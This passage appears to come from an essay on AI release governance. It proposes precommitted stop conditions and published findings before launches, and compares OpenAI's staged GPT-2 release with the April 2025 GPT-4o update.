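The developer would also decide in advance which results would stop the next release. GPT-2's partners could in principle have changed OpenAI's plan, but nobody had said how bad their findings would have to be to do so. A useful condition would set a threshold on a specific measurement, and count testers' serious doubts when there is no measurement. Urgent repairs should be exempt, because delaying OpenAI's restoration of the old GPT-4o would have done more harm than good.

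Finally, the developer would publish its findings before the next launch, while outsiders could still object. The release of GPT-2 followed this schedule more closely than the 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

| Part of the schedule | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Credibility, extremist misuse, bias and detection | None published |
| Observation before the next step | About three months per stage | A small trial of unstated length |
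| Results that could stop the release | Partners' findings or misuse, with no set level | Failed safety tests |
| Published findings | Reports with the last two stages | A review one week after the rollout |

The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI saw the update as a minor change to an existing product. But OpenAI itself concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", and the update reached far more people than GPT-2 did.

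*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including European ones, now require companies to give their reasons for deploying a model. Companies have also started to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, although it is still unclear whether these suit such a fast-changing technology. But a reason for deploying a model may not explain the release date. A developer could close that gap by telling an outside evaluator, before the tests begin, what its questions are, when it plans to release the model and what would make it stop. If the developer later moved the launch because of a rival, the evaluator would have the original plan.
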